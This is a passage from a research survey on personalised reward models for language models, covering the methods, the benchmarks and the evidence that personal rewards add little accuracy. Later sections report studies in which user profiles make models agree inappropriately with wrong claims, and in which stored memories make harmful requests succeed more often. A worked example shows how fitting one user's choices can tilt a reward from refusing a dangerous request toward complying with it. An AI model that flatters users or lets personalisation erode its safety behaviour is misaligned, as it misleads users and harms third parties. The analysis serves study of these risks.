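Chidambaram and colleagues used a validation set with many answers from a small, varied set of people. For each type of person, they took whichever model preferred that type's choices by the widest margin. They chose four groups for both of their simulated datasets, although one contained only three types of people. These margins tend to widen as the number of groups, $K$, grows, because each extra model is another chance to find a good match, but accuracy showed no clear trend with $K$.

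The choice of $K$ also depends on the available memory and training time. With a separate model for each group, memory use grows in proportion to $K$, and training time grows at least as fast. A validation set can show that a group is needed only if it includes people who would belong to that group.

### Groups based on demographics

A developer could group people by country, age or politics instead of clustering them. A newcomer then gets a group reward without making any comparisons. But Halpern and colleagues point out that such traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Combining more traits makes the members of each group more alike, but leaves less data for each group.

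Chidambaram and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who answered survey questions in the proportions recorded for their countries. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy was 73.0% for one pooled model, 73.5% for groups found by EM and 74.0% for models trained on the true country labels. The margin between chosen and rejected answers was wider for the EM models than for the country models. The simulation gave everyone in a country the same answer probabilities, so EM had no structure within countries to find, although the team takes the wider margins as a sign that it did. The margins may just reflect differences in training. The design also favours country labels, because real people from one country differ from each other.

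Learning one reward for each demographic group works badly for people whose tastes are unusual for their background. Someone who wants blunt answers but belongs to a group that mostly prefers tact will get tactful answers, no matter how many comparisons they make.

Groups based on choices can correct that mistake, but they neglect tastes that few people share. The objective adds up the fit over everyone. Suppose a developer can afford one more group. Splitting a large group might improve the fit by 1 unit for each of 400 people, while a new group for ten people with a rare taste might improve it by 10 units each. The algorithm splits the large group, because 400 is more than 100. (A rule that protects the worst-off group can't help these ten people if the clustering never gave them a group.)

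Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in PAL, which can't represent a newcomer whose tastes lie outside the range of the prototypes. If the prototypes are ideal lengths of 100 and 500 words, PAL gives someone who wants 800 words an ideal of at most 500, no matter how many answers they provide.

Halpern and colleagues propose removing outlier rewards to keep extreme views out of an ensemble. A reward counts as an outlier if it disagrees with a random annotator more than $b$ times as often as the best single reward does, plus a small margin. They prove that removing all outliers adds at most $1/(b-1)$ to the typical calibration error. This guarantee is useful only where people mostly agree. To keep the added error to 0.1, $b$ must be at least 11, and if the best single reward disagrees with 20% of votes, no reward can disagree 11 times as often, so none counts as an outlier. A lower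 threshold would remove some rewards, but the rule can't separate dangerous views from harmless minority tastes because it depends only on how often a reward disagrees with people.

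## Whether personal rewards predict real people's choices better

A personal or group reward is useful only if it describes someone's tastes better than a shared reward does. The basic test is to fit the rewards to some of a person's comparisons, then count how many of their remaining choices each reward predicts. In most tests on real people, the gain in accuracy ranges from zero to about two percentage points, and it isn't clear how much of that comes from information about the person.

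### Own, shared and other people's rewards

Suppose 60 of 100 people always choose frank answers, 40 always choose tactful ones, and every test pair contains one of each. A shared reward that favours frankness predicts 60% of the choices, and each person's own reward predicts all of them. A randomly chosen person's reward predicts $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the choices on average.

The borrowed reward, which is learned from someone else's choices, is an important control because a new personal method may beat an older shared reward through a better loss or more careful tuning. If the new method predicts 65% of choices with the right person's reward and 65% with someone else's, while the older shared reward predicts 64%, the extra point doesn't come from matching rewards to people.

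The shared reward is still needed, because a personal reward can predict someone's choices better than another person's reward does but be too noisy to use. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted rewards to about 15 PRISM comparisons per person, the personal rewards predicted 54% of choices and a single reward for everyone predicted 57%.

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so even a clear advantage for personal rewards over rewards borrowed from other participants would be hard to interpret. A reward fitted to someone who mostly asks about cooking may just be better at scoring recipes. Community Alignment is better suited to this test because many of its annotators judged the same responses.

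The possible gain also depends on how often the two rewards disagree. If they pick different responses on a share $d$ of the test pairs, and the personal reward is right on a share $q$ of those, then

$$\text{gain in accuracy} = d\,(2q-1).$$

With $d = 10\%$ and $q = 55\%$, the gain is 1 point. Its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ independent test pairs, which is 1 point for 1,000 pairs and 0.3 points for 10,000. Small studies therefore can't detect gains of this size.

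### Small gains on PRISM and Reddit summaries

The early gain from group rewards that Park and colleagues found on Reddit summaries came from only five annotators, with thousands of comparisons each. Two methods from 2026, MRM and VRF, have since shown gains with much less data per person:

| Method and data | People | Comparisons per person for fitting | Shared reward | Personal rewards | Gain (points) |
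|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM, PRISM | 1,287 | Those in about 3 conversations | 64.4% | 64.9% | 0.5 |
| MRM, Reddit summaries | 40 | 100, or 50 for newcomers | 67.8% | 68.8% | 1.0 |
| MRM, Reddit summaries | 40 | 150, or 50 for newcomers | 68.1% | 69.3% | 1.2 |
| VRF, PRISM | 1,246 | About 9 | 60.1% | 61.8% | 1.7 |
| VRF, Reddit summaries | 40 | 150, or 50 for newcomers | 60.9% | 62.9% | 2.0 |

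Accuracies from the two methods aren't comparable, because the studies used different language models and built their test pairs differently. In both studies, half the people were newcomers whose data wasn't used to train the shared features. Cai and colleagues, who developed MRM, dropped PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations and Reddit annotators with fewer than 50 labels. Lee and colleagues, who developed VRF, used only a demographically balanced part of PRISM and paired the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one.

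Cai and colleagues' main result for PRISM is that MRM predicted 65.3% of choices, using features from a newer pretrained reward model than most competing methods used. With the older features, MRM predicted 64.9%. The older pretrained model alone predicted 59.5%, so fitting one shared reward to PRISM added 4.9 points and switching to MRM added another 0.5.

Even that half-point gain may not come from personalisation. Without the extra weight on people whose choices are hard to predict, MRM's accuracy fell to 64.5%, almost the same as the shared reward's. Cai and colleagues also found only a slight improvement from using two basis rewards instead of one. With one basis reward, a person's weight can only scale that reward or reverse it, so nearly everyone gets the same predictions.

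VRF's larger gain raises similar doubts. When Lee and colleagues replaced its loss with the ordinary loss but kept the personal weights, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared reward's 60.1%. On newcomers, VRF's lead over PAL, its closest competitor, was largest when each person had supplied only one comparison. One comparison reveals little about a person, so part of that lead probably comes from better shared rewards. Comparing each person's reward with another person's would settle this, but the main comparisons in both studies are with shared rewards and other personal methods.

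Several established personal methods did no better than a shared reward on PRISM. Cai and colleagues found that VPL reached 64.3%, LoRe 63.0% and PAL 61.5%, against 64.4% for the shared reward. They acknowledge that most personal methods offer only limited improvement when data are scarce.

They also report that MRM helps the people reward models serve worst. Its accuracy was about 38% for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM participants, 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half, and the other methods did worse. But chance can produce such figures when each person has few test pairs. Suppose a model has a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly, whoever makes it, and each person has ten test pairs, about as many as in Lee and colleagues' PRISM data. Its accuracy would then be 37% for the worst-predicted tenth, 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half. Low scores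 like these don't show that some people have tastes the model can't capture. To find such people, researchers would have to pick out those it predicts worst on one set of choices and measure its accuracy for them on another.

### The bug in LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues originally reported much higher accuracy for LoRe. Eldagla and colleagues traced the difference to a formatting error in the released code and say that private correspondence with LoRe's developers supports this explanation.

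The code stored each preferred response as text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the language model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could identify the preferred response in every pair from the punctuation alone. The test data had the same flaw, so testing on held-out data didn't expose it. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly what the pretrained reward model achieved without any fitting.

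They fixed a second error. LoRe is supposed to keep its basis rewards close to the pretrained reward model, but the code used a column from one of the network's internal matrices instead of the layer that produces the score.

The errors were in the code, so they don't show that LoRe's design is wrong. In later tests by other teams, LoRe matched or trailed a shared reward on PRISM. On Reddit summaries with 100 comparisons per person, it gained 0.5 points in Cai and colleagues' test and 1.8 in Lee and colleagues'.

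Testing each person's choices with another person's reward would have revealed the formatting error. The preferred response could be identified from its punctuation, whoever had chosen it, so the other person's reward would also have scored about 98%.

### No personal gain on Community Alignment

Eldagla and colleagues tested reward basis decomposition, which keeps the personal part of each reward separate, on the English data from Community Alignment. They sampled 200 people from those with at least 50 usable pairs, and the median number of pairs per person in the sample was 225. They held out whole conversation turns instead of individual pairs, so that pairs from the same choice couldn't appear in both training and test data.

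The full method predicted 67.0% of held-out choices, 3.0 percentage points more than the pretrained reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the whole gain came from the shared reward. On the same corrected data, LoRe fell 3.2 points below the pretrained model. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the test choices, so it had mostly memorised individual answers. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to having tuned the penalties in their own method but run LoRe without one.

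To check whether a strong penalty on personal deviations had hidden a real effect, Eldagla and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to 16. The personal part did not improve predictions at any value, including 0. It also did not improve them for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or for the 37 with at least 250.

They also fitted the shared part to 140 people and adapted it to 60 newcomers:

| Pairs from each newcomer | Population's reward | Adapted reward | Difference (points) |
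|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Fitting to five pairs made predictions worse by 0.012 on average, though the results varied by about that much between runs. The population's reward beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points on these newcomers, almost the same gain as for people in the training data.

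The result was also null on PRISM, which had 1,029 people and a median of 15 test pairs each. On both datasets, a person's own reward predicted that person's choices essentially no better than someone else's reward did.

These results conflict less with the positive ones than they seem to. The Community Alignment test had about 9,000 held-out pairs. If personal and shared rewards ranked 5% of them differently, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.24 points, so the test could have missed a gain as small as MRM's half point, but probably not one of two points.

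### Recovering preferences planted in the data

A method may fail to find personal preferences either because there are none or because it can't detect them. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences and tried to recover them.

One experiment used 60 simulated people who liked and disliked different qualities of a text, such as its formatting or confidence. They all judged the same 1,200 responses, and at least two of them disagreed on 37% of the pairs. In one test, a single reward for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each person's own reward predicted 91%. Over four runs, a person's own reward predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than someone else's reward did. The method can therefore find personal preferences when they are strong and fit its assumptions.

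They also added artificial preferences to the real PRISM data. They chose a direction in the 4,096-dimensional feature space, removed whatever preference people had along it, and made half the people favour that direction and the other half oppose it. With about 15 pairs per person, personal rewards predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single reward. PRISM therefore has enough answers per person to reveal at least some kinds of preference.

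But the planted preference was very strong. Even at the weakest nonzero setting, its size was half the median distance between the features of two responses. If real differences between responses were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a typical one would have only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, of its length along a given direction, so the planted signal would be 32 times as large. Real differences aren't spread evenly, but the test is still weak evidence about subtle tastes. It also used only two opposed groups, which are easier to recover than many overlapping tastes.

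### Four explanations for the missing signal

Eldagla and colleagues say their result concerns what their method could recover from these features and this amount of data, and doesn't show that people lack individual preferences. The result has at least four possible explanations.

**People may have few stable tastes that affect these choices.** Much of what looks like personal preference may be random error, since people in *PRISM-X* often contradicted their own ratings. Their views on ideal AI behaviour were stable, but someone with such views can still have no consistent preference between two competent travel guides.

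**Each person may have given too few answers.** This is plausible for PRISM but less convincing for Community Alignment, where even people with 250 pairs showed no benefit. However, 250 pairs come from only about 83 best-of-four choices, of which about 50 were available for training. That is not many for learning several weights when most choices depend on quality that everyone values.

**The comparisons may not bring out differences in taste.** If one response is plainly better, everyone picks it, and the choice doesn't show how their tastes differ. The responses in Community Alignment were deliberately varied, so the null result there counts against this explanation, although varied responses can still differ mostly in quality.

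**The features may be wrong.** Eldagla and colleagues used frozen features from a reward model trained to judge general quality, which may have discarded information about taste. The planted preferences can't test this explanation, because the experimenters put them into the features. Lee and colleagues retrained the whole language model and found a larger gain, and Park and colleagues found a gain when they retrained the upper layers. Both results are consistent with this explanation, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

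Changing the features seems most promising. A direct test would repeat the Community Alignment experiment with the same people and splits, but retrain the language model along with the personal weights. If a person's own reward still did no better than a borrowed one, the first explanation would become much more likely.

### Personal differences in how people use a rating scale

One personal difference is easy to find in PRISM: some people give higher scores than others. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrected for this by converting a shared reward $\hat r$ into each person's predicted score on the 0–100 slider:

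$$\text{score}_i(x,y) = a_i\,\hat r(x,y) + b_i.$$

The offset $b_i$ reflects how generous the person is, and the slope $a_i$ reflects how far their scores spread out. With few ratings per person, both estimates are noisy, so the method pulls them towards the population's values. For the offset,

$$b_i^{\text{shrunk}} = w_i\,b_i + (1-w_i)\,b_{\text{pop}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i},$$

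where $\tau^2$ is the variance of true offsets between people and $V_i$ is the error variance of this person's estimate. Suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and single ratings have a random error of 23. If someone's first five ratings average 20 points above the prediction, $w_i$ is about 0.49 and the method treats the person as 10 points more generous than average. If the 20-point gap persists over 20 ratings, the correction rises to 16 points.

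Personal fits with shrinkage reduced the typical error in predicting held-out scores for 1,394 PRISM participants from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.58%). They helped once each person had given about five ratings, while separate fits without shrinkage needed about 20 to avoid making predictions worse. With only three ratings, shrinkage made predictions slightly worse.

Most of the gain came from correcting for how generously each person rates. Correcting only these offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The benefit of correcting offsets remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores, because an estimate of someone's average rating doesn't depend on which responses they like.

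The correction had no effect on predicted choices, and accuracy was 68.34% with and without it. Adding the same number to two scores, or multiplying both by the same positive number, doesn't change which is higher. A study that measures errors in ratings can therefore show a clear benefit from personal parameters without learning anything about which answers a person prefers. (The correction may still matter when a developer combines people's ratings, because without it a generous rater's scores are higher for every response.)

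### What benchmarks of personalisation measure

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with criteria describing what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The best reward model picked the answer that followed the criteria 75.94% of the time in its best subject area, and Ma and colleagues conclude that current models struggle with personalisation.

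However, these models were never given any information about the user, so the test couldn't show whether they can use it. They did better than chance because some personal criteria overlap with general quality. Human evaluators also rated the rejected answers less helpful, giving them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers. Even a classifier that used only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" reached 61% to 65% accuracy after training on similar pairs.

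Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer 98% to 99% of the time when given the user's criteria. This suggests that a capable model can apply stated preferences, and that finding out what a person wants is the harder problem. But the same model had written both answers from those criteria, so the task was unusually easy for it.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned several personal reward models on other people's data and gave some of them a summary of the user's history. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model was the most accurate of the fine-tuned models in all three subject areas. Each user contributed only one question, so this test shows little about learning a person's tastes from repeated comparisons.

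Accuracy on such pairs may also poorly predict the quality of the answers users would receive. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each choose the best of 16 generated answers, then used another language model to score the chosen answers against the user's criteria. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy chose answers with the second-highest scores. The rankings by accuracy and by answer score had a correlation of 0.26, far too weak to distinguish from chance with only six models.

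### How simulated users inflate the results

On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, VRF predicted 95.3% of choices and the shared reward 90.4%. This 4.9-point gain is nearly three times VRF's gain on PRISM. Each simulated user's utility was a weighted sum of scores from ten existing reward models, which is close to the form VRF assumes. The simulated users made no mistakes, and each comparison set the highest-scoring of eight responses against the lowest-scoring. Real people's tastes may not be weighted sums of a few scores, and people often choose between two similar answers.

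Tests with simulated users can still show that a method works when its assumptions hold, as Eldagla and colleagues' test with planted preferences did, but not how often those assumptions hold for real people or how large the benefit would be.

A related problem is that simulated judges can give personalised answers higher ratings than people do. To test whether VRF selected better answers, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a user's profile and asked which answer suited that user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), five language models were given relevant facts about a user and wrote personalised answers. Human annotators judged 54.6% of these answers no better than a generic one. Every language model that judged the same answers gave higher ratings than the humans did. Several open-weight models gave higher ratings when an answer explicitly mentioned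 a fact about the user, but this made little difference to the human ratings.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the human ratings, but the models' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings. The best language-model judge reached about 0.37. Prediction was difficult partly because the annotators' own ratings had an average correlation of only 0.325 with one another. If the annotators share a common view and otherwise make independent errors, a perfect prediction of that view would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the average of three ratings, well above what the reward models achieved.

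The three annotators were also judging what would suit somebody else. A reward model that matched them perfectly would predict outsiders' opinions of what suits the user, which may differ from the user's own. The low correlation therefore shows that general judgements of personalised answers are hard to predict, but not whether a reward fitted to the user's own choices would do better.

### What a convincing study would report

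A study that claims a benefit from personal rewards should compare several rewards on the same held-out choices:

- the person's own reward;
- the same model with the personal part removed, and a separately trained shared reward with the same features and equally careful tuning;
- another person's reward, averaged over many random swaps;
- a reward for the person's group, to show whether individual weights add anything to a few common types.

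The study should report accuracy for newcomers after different numbers of answers, including zero, so that developers can see when adapting to them starts to help. It should also report how many people it excluded for having too little data, since a deployed system would have to serve them too.

The held-out choices should come from prompts that don't appear in the training data, and some of those prompts should be the same for everyone. Error estimates should treat people, not pairs, as the independent units. Eldagla and colleagues found that random initialisation alone changed validation accuracy by about 3 points, more than most of the gains in this literature, so they started every configuration from the same values when tuning.

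Researchers who find no reliable benefit from personal rewards should add artificial preferences to their data, making them weaker until the method no longer detects them. This would set an upper limit on how strong any undetected real preferences could be, at least for preferences that the features can represent.

Finally, a study should estimate how much accuracy personal rewards could add. No shared reward can do better than always predicting the majority's choice, and researchers can estimate that limit when many people judge the same pair. They can estimate the limit for personal rewards by asking each person the same question twice. If people follow their preference with probability $p$ each time, independently, their two answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 82% would imply $p = 0.9$, so even a perfect personal reward would predict only 90% of choices. A gain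 of 2 points would then be a small part of the possible 15 if the majority's choice predicts 75% of choices, but the whole possible gain if it predicts 88%.

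## What personalisation can cost, and proposals to limit it

In data from real people, personal rewards predict choices at best slightly better than a shared reward does. Fitting a reward to one person can change parts of the model's behaviour that the person never meant to change, such as refusing dangerous requests or correcting a false belief.

### Losses on safety and reasoning tests

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both the gains and the losses from personalisation. They compared eight approaches, including a pretrained reward model, a pooled reward, a separate reward model for each person, VPL, and PRM (a shared model that receives a learned code for each person). One dataset was the Reddit summaries, with the five most active annotators. The other two used simulated users. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models stood in for people,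 and in P-SOUPS, users had opposite tastes in style, expertise and informativeness.

Personalisation helped most where users disagreed most. With the largest training sets, PRM predicted 68% of choices on the Reddit summaries, compared with 64% for the pooled reward. It predicted 88% compared with 74% on PersonalLLM, and 86% compared with 49% on P-SOUPS.

One PersonalLLM user disagreed with the majority on two-thirds of pairs. The pooled reward predicted 35% of this user's choices, which is worse than guessing. A separate model for this user predicted 71%, while PRM predicted only 57%. PRM was the most accurate method for six of the other seven users, so sharing information between users improved accuracy for most of them but reduced it for the one who had least in common with the rest. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled reward's for all eight users, which looks like the posterior collapse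 described earlier.

Dong and colleagues then tested the fitted rewards on RewardBench, a set of response pairs, each with an agreed better answer. The pretrained model had scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning.

| Fitted to | Safety, separate models | Safety, pooled | Reasoning, separate models | Reasoning, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 93% | 87% | 84% | 83% |
| PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
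| P-SOUPS | 82% | 70% | 77% | 58% |

They call the losses a "personalization tax" and report a drop in safety of up to 20%. But the pooled reward model lost more than the separate models on every dataset. On P-SOUPS it lost 22 points of safety without learning anything about anyone's preferences. So the losses seem to come from fine-tuning on these comparisons, whether or not the resulting model is personalised. The test covers only reward models, and a language model trained on them might lose more or less.

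### How fitting a person's choices can erode shared behaviour

The logistic loss depends only on the comparisons in the training data. If a person has never compared answers to a dangerous request, the loss does not prevent the reward for such answers from changing.

Suppose a reward has two features, directness and caution, with pretrained weights of 0 and 2. Someone who asks about cooking and travel always picks the answer that leaves out needless warnings, which scores 1 point higher on directness and 1 point lower on caution. The pretrained reward gives each of these choices a 12% chance. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two answers' scores, so the directness weight rises by as much as the caution weight falls. When the weights reach 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance is 73%.

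Suppose the same person's model gets a dangerous request. A refusal scores 2 on caution and 0 on directness, and a compliant answer scores 0 on caution and 1 on directness. The pretrained weights give the refusal a reward of 4 and the compliant answer 0, but the fitted weights give the refusal 1 and the compliant answer 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, policy training would multiply the odds of complying rather than refusing by about 150.

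A developer could freeze the weight on caution and fit only the weight on directness. To reach 73% again, directness then needs a weight of 3, and the refusal still scores higher, by 4 to 3. But this person always picks the direct answer, so further training would push the weight on directness past 4 and reverse the result. The developer would therefore also need to limit this weight. Both fixes are harder in a neural network, which has no single weight for caution, though a developer can mix safety comparisons into each person's training data.

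A similar problem can arise when a model trains on a user's history instead of their comparisons. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) reports an experiment on 50 synthetic users. Training a small adapter on each user's history was 47 points better at matching the user's style than retrieving passages from that history. But retrieval was 90 points better at declining to answer when the history didn't contain the answer. The retrieval prompt told the model to abstain in such cases, so the comparison probably overstates the damage from training.

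*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) tested 14 models and found that adding a user's preferences to the prompt can make factual answers less reliable, even though the models' weights don't change.

### The argument for personal preferences

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Gârbacea (2026) argues that these risks are worth managing because aggregating preferences has drawbacks too. Gârbacea starts from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule for ranked options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem doesn't formally cover RLHF, and uses it only to motivate the claim that every way of combining conflicting preferences favours some values over others.

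A compromise may suit few people. Suppose 60% of users prefer the same option on each of three independent matters, such as formality, detail and directness. A model that follows the majority each time suits $0.6^3 \approx 22\%$ of users on all three. The other 78% get at least one thing they didn't want. Gârbacea adds that a few thousand annotators represent billions of users, and that their recorded choices stay fixed while users' needs change.

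Gârbacea concludes that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. That would hold if the personal rewards were accurate and affected nobody else, but neither is guaranteed. For example, a reward fitted to a few answers can predict less accurately than a shared one. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15–30% on the LaMP benchmark, but its tasks, such as guessing a user's product ratings, don't test rewards learned from comparisons.

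The paper answers several objections more persuasively. Users who seem satisfied with a common model have never tried a personal one. Costs are falling, since one system already serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. Users' moods and urgency change, but their tastes in style and level of expertise are fairly stable, so a developer can treat the two groups differently.

### Bounded personalisation

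Gârbacea doesn't propose letting everything vary. Under "bounded personalization", the test is mainly who bears the effects:

| Treatment | Examples | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| May vary freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise | The effects fall mostly on the user |
| May vary with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users | The user can see, control and contest the adjustment |
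| Stays common | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others | The rule applies whatever the user prefers |

Tone and accuracy are hard to separate in practice. A writer who picks softened criticism of a short story over frank criticism is choosing a tone, but if the same writer picks unearned praise, they are choosing an inaccurate answer. Both choices reach the reward model as a preference for the kinder response.

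Gârbacea wants the boundaries to be set through "transparent deliberation and contestable processes", much as legal systems set common rules for people with different values. Companies would document the boundaries, independent auditors would check them, and regulators would give users rights to see, correct and delete their profiles. Users could override anything the system had inferred about them. The proposal doesn't settle who makes the final decision when people disagree about a boundary. Somebody would still have to aggregate those conflicting preferences, so personalisation narrows the problem of combining preferences without removing it.

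### Flattery and reinforcement of existing views

There is good evidence that telling a model about its user makes it more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then generated personal advice with and without a memory profile based on each person's conversations. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect for GPT-5.1. Explanations of political topics also moved towards the user's views, but only when the model could infer those views.

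Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. They used 3,298 messages written for synthetic users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

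Both results concern information in the prompt, and neither team tested personal rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer by training one copy of a small Llama model against an AI judge that favoured a value such as supportiveness, and another against a judge that favoured the opposite. For all 20 values, the first copy agreed inappropriately more often than the second, by 3 points on average and by 6 for supportiveness. They had selected the values to bring out this effect, and randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions. Still, someone who consistently picks supportive answers would push a personal reward towards inappropriate agreement.

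Personal rewards could flatter people more or less than a pooled reward would, depending on what the majority likes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also graded existing preference data. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, they preferred the more validating response 23 percentage points more often than the less validating one. A pooled reward fitted to those choices would favour flattery for everybody, while personal rewards could avoid flattering users who want correction. In Community Alignment, users preferred the less validating response by 2 points, so pooling would give slight protection against flattery, and personal rewards would remove that protection for people who enjoy being flattered.

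Halpern and colleagues also mention a longer-term worry, that personalisation narrows what people read and hardens their views. For language models, this worry still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Jain and colleagues measured what models wrote but not whether users' beliefs changed, and *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), which documents factual errors caused by personalisation, calls for long-term studies of people's beliefs. Gârbacea points to the opposite danger, citing a finding that prolonged use of language models produced nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Pooled rewards may not be the cause of that effect, however.

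### Privacy, other people and common standards

The evidence on privacy comes mainly from recommender systems. *RAID* (2025) describes how an attacker can predict people's gender from their film ratings with a simple classifier, and *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites work that did this using only a small set of users who had disclosed their gender. The weights in a personal reward plausibly carry the same risk because they summarise the same sort of data, but this is an inference. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted control over what a chatbot stored, and had particular trouble managing facts it had inferred.

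Differential privacy, which limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record or person, offers partial protection. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) prove that applying it to reward learning adds a term to the error. Experiments in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) show that protecting everything a person contributed is harder than protecting single labels. Differential privacy can protect people's contributions to the shared features, but a personal reward is useful only if it depends heavily on one person, so whoever stores it learns something about them, and no better algorithm will change that.

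The evidence that personalisation harms third parties is indirect. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) gave chatbots memories of ordinary, harmless conversations and found that, in most categories, harmful requests succeeded more often than with no memory. Detailed memories increased their success more than abstract ones. These results show that safeguards weakened, but not that anyone was harmed. The rest of the case is argument rather than evidence. If someone asks for a message to a former partner and picks the most hurtful draft, their personal reward rises and the recipient has no say. A pooled reward doesn't represent the recipient either, but some annotators would mark that draft down because they would hate to receive it.

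The concern that personalisation erodes common standards also rests only on argument so far. If every user has a different model, auditors can't test them all, and two people who ask the same question can't assume they got the same treatment. Gârbacea replies that developers don't have to choose between personalisation and common standards, because core rules can stay the same for everyone while style varies.

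LoRe's design would make auditing easier because each personal reward is a weighted average of $k$ basis rewards. If all $k$ score a refusal above a dangerous answer, every personal reward does too, so an auditor could check $k$ rewards instead of millions. This shortcut fails if the weights can be negative, as they can in reward basis decomposition.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

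Major laboratories already draw boundaries of this kind in their published specifications. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out three levels. Users and developers can't override hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. They can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction. The model may depart from guidelines on tone and style based on context alone. The second level is looser than Gârbacea's proposal, in which no stated preference can change factual accuracy.

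OpenAI revised the specification on 29 October 2026. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the order of authority barely changed. But OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style because it held that style should follow each user's preferences, as Infobae reported in *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI also added a section on context, memory and personalisation. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has described themselves as a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they ask for a partisan account. Another rule covers third parties. If a user has mentioned a friend's recent sobriety, the model should plan a suitable party without revealing the sobriety in the invitation.

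OpenAI sets the boundaries, and its staff approve the changes after taking public comments. Developers adjust the models' behaviour within OpenAI's limits, and users adjust it within the limits developers set. The company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the updated guidelines, as CNA noted in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Anthropic relies less on rules. When it presented its constitution for Claude, it said that it keeps "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours and otherwise wants the model to use judgement.

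OpenAI describes personalisation through custom instructions, settings and memory. Its *Model Release Notes* mention a menu where users choose a base style, warmth and use of emoji. None of these features involves fitting a reward to each user. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use personal rewards, because it deliberately leaves training methods out of the specification. But since the features it describes rely on instructions, settings and memory, the findings on profiles and memory are more directly relevant to current products than the RewardBench losses are.

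Instructions are also more practical because a user can read and delete a sentence in a profile but can't interpret eight unnamed weights. OpenAI's rule against inferring a wish for partisan answers would be hard to apply to a personal reward, which is inferred entirely from the user's choices. Someone who keeps picking answers that favour their party may like the politics, the tone or both. To follow the rule, the reward would have to learn the preference for tone without learning the one for politics.

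## Combining separate preferences into one policy

Even with personalisation, some questions still need the same answer for everyone, and many developers will serve one model to all their users anyway. Developers can avoid the accidental compromise of a pooled reward by estimating a separate reward for each person or group, then combining these rewards with a welfare function they have chosen openly.

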